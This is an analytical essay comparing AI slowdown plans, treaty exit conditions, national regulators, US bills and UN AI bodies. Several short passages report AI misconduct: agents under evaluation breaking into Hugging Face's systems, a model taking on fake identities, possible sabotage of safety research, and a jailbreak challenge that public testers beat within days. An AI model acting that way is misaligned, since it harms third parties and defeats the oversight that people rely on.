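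Alexander supports this with the history of arms control. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A long halt would also give a secret project more time. He cites an estimate that a country could hide about 1.5 per cent of AI compute and would need more than ten years to turn it into a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would let ever smaller groups build dangerous AI.

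All these dangers apply to Plan A as well, since it lasts eleven years. From its own modelling, the team estimates about an even chance that an international slowdown would break down or weaken seriously in its first ten years. Plan A also adds a danger because it builds so many chips. Kokotajlo acknowledges that a race after a collapse could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. If each tenfold increase in compute made an intelligence explosion five times as fast, the 200-fold increase by 2034 would compress a year of progress into about nine days.

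Destroying the new data centres is meant to prevent this. Kokotajlo would also give each side switches to disable the other's chips. But destroying the data centres would not erase the published research or the skills of dozens of companies that had reached the frontier. Each government would also have to trust that the other was not hiding spare chips at home.

The treaty is also vulnerable to a sudden race. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, and instead rely on enforcement to catch violators in time.

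If the treaty collapsed, the race would restart with older models and less safety research. If Plan A collapsed, many actors would still have expert-level AI and any compute that had not been destroyed. Plan A is therefore the better choice only if the destruction of compute works, and no government could fully test that beforehand.

### Does Plan A allow too much or forbid too much?

One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that Plan A does too little about research. The reader worried that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, after which controls on data centres would not help. The reader would prefer to forbid researchers from sharing such discoveries, as the United States once did with radar.

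The team replied that Plan A does slow algorithmic progress, and that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew about such an algorithm, each could run it secretly. This is a serious problem for secrecy, but it doesn't show that publication is safe, since publication would give the algorithm to everyone. Scher and colleagues propose stopping the research itself to avoid both outcomes.

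The AI Futures Project and Scher and colleagues disagree more deeply about expert-level AI. The AI Futures Project expects people to get useful alignment research from systems they don't fully trust, if they guard those systems well. Scher and colleagues call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble". Early expert-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. Plan A has some support, because today's models do a lot of useful work even though they sometimes deceive people. But an expert-level system could sabotage its research in ways that reviewers would miss, and nobody has yet guarded billions of such systems.

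Other critics think Plan A forbids too much. Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, warned that it could expand state power in the name of transparency. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan spreads power among many companies, and that transparency would let the public see the strong powers governments already have over AI companies. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that officials would not have to monitor personal devices. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could link together in secret. This argument holds only while algorithms improve slowly and consumer devices don't multiply.

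Scher and colleagues face the same objection about state power. They reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. They propose narrow legal powers and joint international control as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close. Otherwise, the treaty would create new powers over researchers and computing to prevent a danger that might not arise for decades.

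Alexander nearly dismisses that possibility, writing that if AI were going to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he would be wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". But a delay would still matter to the people who went without those inventions because of it. Plan A handles slow progress better than the treaty does, because its ceiling on capability has little effect while AI remains far below it, whereas the treaty's fixed limit on training applies no matter how harmless the models turn out to be.

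### How earlier treaties ended

Neither plan states exactly what evidence would be enough to lift its limits. Finke (2026) studies this question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* for an agreement that caps training compute, like the one Scher and colleagues propose. The cap rises when a "relaxation condition" is met. Finke imagines a series of gradual increases, the last large enough to end the agreement in practice.

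Of the eight treaty regimes surveyed, some had expiry dates, but none defined what success would end the treaty entirely. Their exit clauses mainly cover countries that want to leave before the goal is reached.

| Treaty | Planned length | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| START (long-range nuclear weapons, 1991) | 15 years | 6 months | Later treaties replaced it, and the last expired in 2026 |
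| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but many members do not recognise it |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | No nuclear-armed country has signed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
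| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left, but Russia admitted a violation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and left again |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol (1985 and 1987) | Unlimited | 1 year | Almost every country has joined |

Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty requires three. The error does not affect his main finding.

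Countries that left treaties mostly did so because their interests had changed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted defences against terrorists and hostile states. Changing interests would put more pressure on an AI agreement, since estimates of AI's risks and benefits can change within months.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, countries generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, although its members can all agree to end it. But a country may still try to leave if circumstances change so radically that the basis for its consent no longer exists. Finke thinks this could happen if a country outside the agreement came close to overtaking its members.

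### When should the limits loosen?

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests, in order of importance. First, a condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the danger has really fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy it early and others may try to block it. Second, it should preserve sovereignty by leaving countries a plausible way out, because otherwise they may refuse to sign or may cheat. Third, everyone should be able to verify whether it has been met. Fourth, a similar condition should ideally have worked before.

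| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
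| Conditions that the members set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A time limit is easy to check, but companies could spend the final year preparing to race. If incidents are counted instead, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one on purpose. Few incidents under strict limits would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them, so Finke's rating of "medium" for accuracy seems generous. If a global project required a particular country's membership, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

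Progress in preparedness, which covers both alignment research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the closest measure of what matters, but it is hard to turn into a test. A council of experts could estimate the risk of catastrophe, but governments might not accept its judgement of how much risk is tolerable. The council could instead look for specific achievements, such as a mathematical proof that a capable system meets safety requirements, or an explanation of its outputs that people can understand.

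Even a test that seems simple can mislead. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that used the first result as its condition for loosening limits would have loosened them too soon.

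Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The restrictions would start at once and last five years, while a new organisation worked out what would make further development safe. Its conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the member countries would then have to approve them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the restrictions by two years or end the agreement.

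This approach borrows from the ozone treaties, where governments first agreed to cooperate on research and later accepted binding cuts. Finke reverses part of that order because AI is advancing too quickly to delay limits. Five years would also be long enough to see how the restrictions affect safety research.

The weak point is disagreement between countries. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a country that wants to resume racing can reject the proposed conditions and let the agreement lapse. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the limits would stay until the members decided that conditions had improved, so a country that opposed relaxing them would have more leverage. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen subset of countries could be enough. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote for tightening limits is a precedent for such a rule, but the United States and China would probably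 each insist on being in the subset.

### Leaving early

Finke would let a country withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. In his example, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members would want to be free of their obligations before the data centre was finished. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, although the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale centre is twelve months.

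Four months' notice of withdrawal is short compared with the notice periods in most international agreements. In a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites, about 72 per cent have longer ones. A short period protects members from outsiders by letting them leave quickly, but it also gives the remaining members little time to respond. In the race that *AI 2040* describes, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI automates coding, so four months would be about a third of that time.

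If members could track chips everywhere, they would know about a rival's data centre in advance and could safely agree to a longer period. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

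## Can national governments keep to a long-term plan?

Plan A, the slowdown described in *AI 2040*, would last from 2029 to 2040. It would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 and five congressional elections, any of which could put people in office who dislike the deal or no longer worry about AI. Some policies last that long. Britain has paid state pensions since 1909, but pensioners vote and know what they would lose, whereas people saved from a disaster by an AI policy would never know it had saved them.

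### Why governments discount the future

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill discuss short-term thinking in government in a chapter of *The Long View*, edited by Cargill and John (2021). Elected officials usually look two to five years ahead, and official estimates of a law's cost seldom go beyond a decade. Some of this short-term focus is reasonable, because distant benefits are less certain. But people also respond more to vivid threats than to slow trends, and they tend to repeat what worked last time. John and MacAskill suggest that some officials treated Covid-19 like SARS and MERS instead of studying how the new virus spread.

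Elections make it harder for governments to keep to a long-term plan. A government that pays for protection bears the cost now, while a successor gets the credit if people notice that a disaster was prevented. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

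Governments also break promises, a problem economists call time inconsistency. A government may sincerely promise to block any dangerous AI model, then relent when the model is popular and an election is near. Companies that expect this have little reason to prepare.

Suppose a safety programme costs 10 now and yields 30 in twelve years, unless a later government cancels it. If each of three elections brings a 30 per cent chance of cancellation, the programme has a 34 per cent chance of surviving. Its expected benefit is then 10.3, barely more than its cost. Cutting the chance of cancellation to 10 per cent per election would raise the expected benefit to 21.9. Making a policy harder to cancel can therefore be worth a lot, but the same protection would preserve a bad policy, and under deep uncertainty many policies will turn out to be bad.

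### Bodies that speak for future generations

Several countries have given somebody the job of defending people who cannot vote yet.

| Body | Powers | Size | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future (1993) | Answers the government's report on the future once a term and advises other committees | 17 members of parliament and a few staff | Permanent since 2000 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills | A small office in parliament | No new commissioner after 2006, and parliament repealed the law in 2010 |
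| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations (2008) | Could investigate complaints, join court cases and seek to stop environmental damage | About 35 staff | Became a deputy with weaker powers in 2012 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner (2016) | Reviews public bodies, which must follow the advice or explain publicly why not | Roughly £1.5 million a year | Still operating |

The Finnish committee rarely handles bills, so it is hard to name a decision it changed. Its influence comes mainly from educating politicians, including Jyrki Katainen, a former chair who became prime minister. The committee has lasted partly because it threatens nobody.

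The best-known Welsh decision came in 2019, when the First Minister cancelled a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed the motorway, but a planning inspector had recommended building it. The First Minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so he might have cancelled it even without a commissioner. The law behind the office is also hard to enforce. When campaigners used it to challenge a school closure, a judge found that it set only general aims.

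Hungary's ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, had more power to obstruct. His office opposed a power plant near the vineyards of Tokaj, a World Heritage site, and investors never completed it. Israel's commissioner could not veto bills but could delay them by asking for time to study them, and members of parliament came to resent the interference.

John and MacAskill conclude from the Hungarian and Israeli cases that bodies with a veto or similar power are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. Two cases are weak evidence for this. Hungary's new government was rewriting the whole constitution and merged several ombudsmen at once, so it may not have objected to representing future generations in particular. Israel's commission had less power than their description implies. If anything, that makes its fate more discouraging, since even the ability to cause delay was enough to provoke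 opposition.

### Four proposals for reform

The most modest of John and MacAskill's proposals is a research institute inside government that chooses its own subjects. Professional associations, rather than politicians, could select its staff, and the legislature could be required to read its reports and reply. The closest precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful. By one estimate, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion, although falling oil prices would probably have ended much of that spending anyway. Congress still abolished the office, which had helped the legislature as a whole but had no group of voters who depended on it.

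They also propose a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary and give non-binding advice. Members would not need donors or re-election. Ireland's citizens' assembly is an encouraging example, because its work led to the 2018 referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion. But politicians had given the assembly that question, and voters made the final decision. Politicians might find it easier to ignore an assembly that chose its own questions.

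Under the third proposal, legislators would publish a "posterity impact statement" for any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years. Harm in a century would count as much as the same harm today. The penalty for a damaging bill could be embarrassment, or even an insurance premium that legislators pay to cover the expected damage. A bill in Britain's House of Lords would have made public bodies assess effects at least 25 years ahead, but it did not become law.

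The most radical idea, which John and MacAskill call speculative, is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Its members would be citizens and experts chosen by lot, and no bill could pass without its consent. Decades later, their successors might set these members' pensions according to how well their decisions had turned out. The successors would expect the same judgment from a later house, so every member would have a reason to think ahead.

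This last proposal is the hardest to reconcile with democracy. Future people cannot choose, correct or dismiss their representatives, so members of the house would be enforcing their own opinions about what future people will want. In AI policy, one member could block a slowdown because it delays cures, another could block rapid development because it risks extinction, and both could claim to speak for future generations. Defenders can reply that present voters already make irreversible decisions for people who had no say. That is a good reason to let someone argue for future people's interests, but a weaker reason to give unelected people a veto. Advisory bodies mostly avoid the objection because elected politicians still decide.

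Advice may achieve little, though, and assessments can become paperwork. Environmental impact statements for American federal projects took four and a half years on average in the 2010s. A similar requirement could delay an AI safety law until the technology has changed. Pensions that depend on results decades away also suit climate policy better than a technology that could become dangerous within a few years. For AI, the research institute is the most useful of the four, provided its staff can examine models as well as write about them.

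### What can AI policy borrow from central banks and aviation?

A government has a reason to promise low inflation and then cut interest rates before an election. Independent central banks exist because of this problem, known as time inconsistency. In the 1990s Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that inflation from 1955 to 1988 averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7 per cent in several countries with the least independent ones. Growth was no slower where banks were independent. Some of the difference in inflation may arise because countries that dislike inflation create independent banks, but central bank independence has spread widely and lasted.

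In Britain's version, the elected government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. AI policy could copy this division, with a legislature deciding how much risk the public should bear and an agency deciding which models meet that standard. The agency's performance would be harder to judge than the Bank's, because inflation figures come out every month and nobody can measure the risk of losing control of AI. The agency could fail for years without anyone noticing, or claim success while restricting harmless models.

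Aviation regulators instead make decisions about particular products, which is closer to what regulating AI involves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes the US Federal Aviation Administration as the model. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for danger in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release, but only over those four risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei thinks stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

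The FAA's history shows the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 because of a faulty flight-control system, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the model only after most other countries had. AI regulators would depend on companies at least as much, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the newest systems. The FAA also learns from crashes, which a separate agency investigates, but an AI regulator may not get a second chance after a loss of control.

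| Design | Technical staff it would need | Access to models | Power to act | Protection from capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-generations commissioner | A few experts who can judge test results | A right to see those results | Public advice that ministers must answer | One long term in office |
| Central bank model | Specialists at close to industry pay | Continuous, including models that companies use only internally | Sets limits itself, within a goal set by the legislature | Long, staggered terms and its own income |
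| Aviation model | Examiners who can keep up with every release | Before release and after major changes | Grants and withdraws approval | A separate accident investigator and limits on self-certification |
| Testing institute in a ministry | Specialist testers | A legal right, or agreements with companies | None, so ministers must act on its findings | Published results |

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to permanently ban superintelligence would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The department would be less protected from political change than any independent agency, because a president could dismiss its head at any time. It could therefore reverse course after one election.

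### Britain's testing institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It has hired more than 100 technical staff, many from leading AI companies and universities, and in 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year. It tests frontier models, often before release, and studies ways to make them safer. In 2026 it reported that an Anthropic model had taken on several fake identities (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

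The institute shows that a government can recruit people who understand frontier models if it pays them well and gives them interesting work. But it was created without an act of Parliament, relies on agreements with companies for access, and cannot stop a release. A company that disliked its findings could offer less access next time, and a minister could close the institute or change its task. When it was renamed in February 2025, its focus narrowed to security, with less attention to problems such as bias. Most of the companies whose models it tests are American, so the British government would have little power over how they develop AI even if the institute found something alarming.

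### How the United States came to license models informally

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out that CAISI rests on a decision by the Commerce Secretary rather than on a law, so another secretary could undo it.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls,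 which normally keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. By August, officials had defined the covered models as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. The definition has no numerical threshold, so officials have wide discretion over which models it includes.

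The episode is evidence that governments can sometimes act quickly on AI. Officials removed two models from the market within days of the order, using powers they already had. But The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Companies cannot plan around rules they have not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials acted because of danger or because they disliked a company. A system based on the president's discretion can also end when the president leaves office, so it does little to secure long-term commitment.

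According to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026), the White House has since added a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The three proposals in Congress

As of early December, Congress has three serious proposals that would replace this arrangement with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

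| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Stage | Introduced in July and revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
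| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | None set directly | None set directly | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in the resources used |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which matters because recursive self-improvement could happen entirely inside a company. The regulator could also require human oversight of research, so in practice it could forbid fully automated AI development. Developers would be liable for unintended harm that their models caused to other people.

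The July version of the FRONTIER Act is less strict but shows in detail how emergency powers could work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons, attacks without human oversight or escape from control. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew the final order only with new findings. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

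These safeguards would have made the June action against Anthropic easier to challenge. The July text would also have made such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not have used export controls for that purpose, though they might have given a different reason for using them.

The July version has two weaknesses. First, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge their safety, which gives the auditor a reason to please its customer. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. A government watchdog would report every year on the auditors' independence, but only after the fact. Second, the auditors' test is generous, because a model passes if its expected benefits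 outweigh its catastrophic risk. As Bostrom's calculations show, someone who expects AI to extend everyone's life by centuries could use this test to accept an enormous risk.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day. Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November, so a year of fines for one violation would equal 0.03 per cent of that. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day. Doing so wilfully would also be a crime, which would probably worry executives more than the fines.

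### Would these laws last?

A regulator also needs enough staff. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes an earlier House draft that would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Five companies at that minimum would together spend more than 160 times CAISI's proposed budget each year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, warns against letting a developer release a model if CAISI misses a deadline. Under such a rule, an understaffed agency would have to test every model but could not block releases when it fell behind. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier companies, government testers could be faster and more independent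 than a new industry of private auditors.

Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department creates another problem, because the department's main job is to promote American business. In 1996, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation after a fatal crash drew attention to the conflict between that duty and safety. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge, who would be far less independent than a central banker. Supporters can reply that a new independent agency would take years to build. Congress could place the regulator in the department at first and set a date for moving it out, but none of the three proposals is known to do so.

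Companies are also trying to shape the rules. Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill before Amodei announced his five principles for legislation. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups had already asked the Senate to ensure that the government, not AI companies, sets the standards.

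Political support has shifted quickly. In June, the House draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The July version of the FRONTIER Act and a September Senate draft would still have overridden state laws on frontier safety. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act may have lost some support because of this change, since the July version had three Republican sponsors and the new one has none so far.

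Timing is a problem for all three proposals. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, but they would need many Republican votes to override a presidential veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. If it became law in March 2027, most of its rules would begin in September 2028, just before a presidential election. Advances in AI might already have made some of those rules outdated by then.

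American states may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) considers them the best hope for fast action. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. A California law would not depend on who won the presidency in 2028, and most leading American developers are based in the state. But Congress could still override it, and California cannot negotiate limits with China.

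## What can international bodies do, and would a new one do more?

California could cap recursive self-improvement in its own laboratories, but an AI system that escaped human control in another country could still reach Californian computers over the internet. Any long-term plan therefore depends partly on other governments. International bodies can help by assessing evidence, setting standards, checking compliance, sharing benefits, doing research together or responding to emergencies, though a body that does one of these tasks well may be no use for another.

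| Function | Who does it in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report | A right to see companies' unpublished results |
| Setting standards | Industrial standards bodies such as ISO and IEEE, and the OECD | Agreed limits on the risks of frontier models |
| Checking compliance | National regulators and the EU, within their own borders | Any worldwide inspector |
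| Sharing benefits | UN agencies, donor governments and developers of open models | Steady funding |
| Joint research | A network of national AI institutes | A shared laboratory with enough compute |
| Responding to emergencies | National cybersecurity agencies | A duty to warn other countries |

The EU can act against models sold in its market. No worldwide body can enter a data centre without permission or order a company to stop training a model. Existing worldwide bodies mostly produce reports, tests and recommendations, which governments and companies may ignore.

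### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to civilian AI, even though fear of a rival's military lead is one of the main reasons countries race to develop AI.

The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts for the panel after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. António Guterres chose the first 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial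 Intelligence Panel* records that the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate". Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian expert was too close to the Russian state.

The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, with a full report to follow in 2027. Besides reporting on capabilities and risks, the panel counted more than 40 kinds of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that their effectiveness in practice is rarely measured.

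The UN's AI panel has little power. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. It analyses existing research and does not test models, and the resolution that created it gives it no right to see what companies keep secret.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work quickly. On 21 September 2026 it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggests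 that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since a failure at one company could spread across borders.

### How does the panel compare with the IPCC?

The closest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. AI has a second scientific review, which governments commissioned at the first AI summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

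| | UN panel on AI | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments in choosing experts | The General Assembly appoints all 40 | Governments nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects them | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominate advisers |
| Time between full reports | One year | Six to seven years | About one year |
| Do governments approve the text? | No | Yes, they approve the summary line by line | No |
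| Talks that it informs | Global Dialogue | UN climate negotiations | AI summits |

The IPCC's pace would be far too slow for AI, which changes within months. But its slow procedure gives many reviewers time to check the text, and a government that has approved a sentence about climate change cannot easily dismiss it later. Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN AI panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

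Oweke negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run. Richer countries refused to allow any channel for political influence. The two sides eventually adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it was unclear whether governments would filter the panel's conclusions. The panel has since said that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, but their other criticisms still stand. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. It reports a "broad consensus" without showing where members disagreed. Candidates had to declare their interests to the UN, but the panel's report does not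 include the declarations, even though, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. Still, publishing the declarations would take little effort, and the European Medicines Agency already publishes those of its experts.

They also object that the panel relies on developers' tests after warning against doing so. This is hard to avoid while only developers can examine their unreleased models. A right of access to those models, rather than better procedures, would solve the problem.

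Yoshua Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the report for its central idea, the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, calls the panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already cover the same ground. The best reply is that many more governments helped create the panel, so more of them may accept its findings.

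Even widely accepted evidence may not lead to enough action. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped governments agree on a climate convention two years later, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent. Governments largely accepted the science but continued to argue about who should pay.

### What can the Global Dialogue decide?

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. The first was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired it, then wrote an 18-page summary.

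The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the chairs found emerging agreement: AI could do much for development if countries build their own capacity; large gaps remain in computing power, data and skills; human rights need protection, especially those of children; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These points would not constrain a frontier developer, and hardly any government would object to them.

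Governments disagreed once the discussion became more specific. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), from the international law journal blog EJIL: Talk!, compared their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay tied AI to international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand, in which governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first.

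The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job than the chairs of the first. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The result will feed into a UN review in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. It would be the first text from the process that governments have agreed to, though it would not be binding.

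The basic difficulty, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that including every country makes the Dialogue legitimate but also pushes the outcome towards whatever the most reluctant country will accept. The General Assembly could outvote the United States, as it did over the panel. But the United States dominates AI computing, and its delegate told the Assembly that it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies".

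### Summits, testing institutes and a European treaty

Smaller groups of countries have produced somewhat more concrete results. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. The most recent summit was in New Delhi in February 2026, and the Safety Report came out on 3 February to inform it (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

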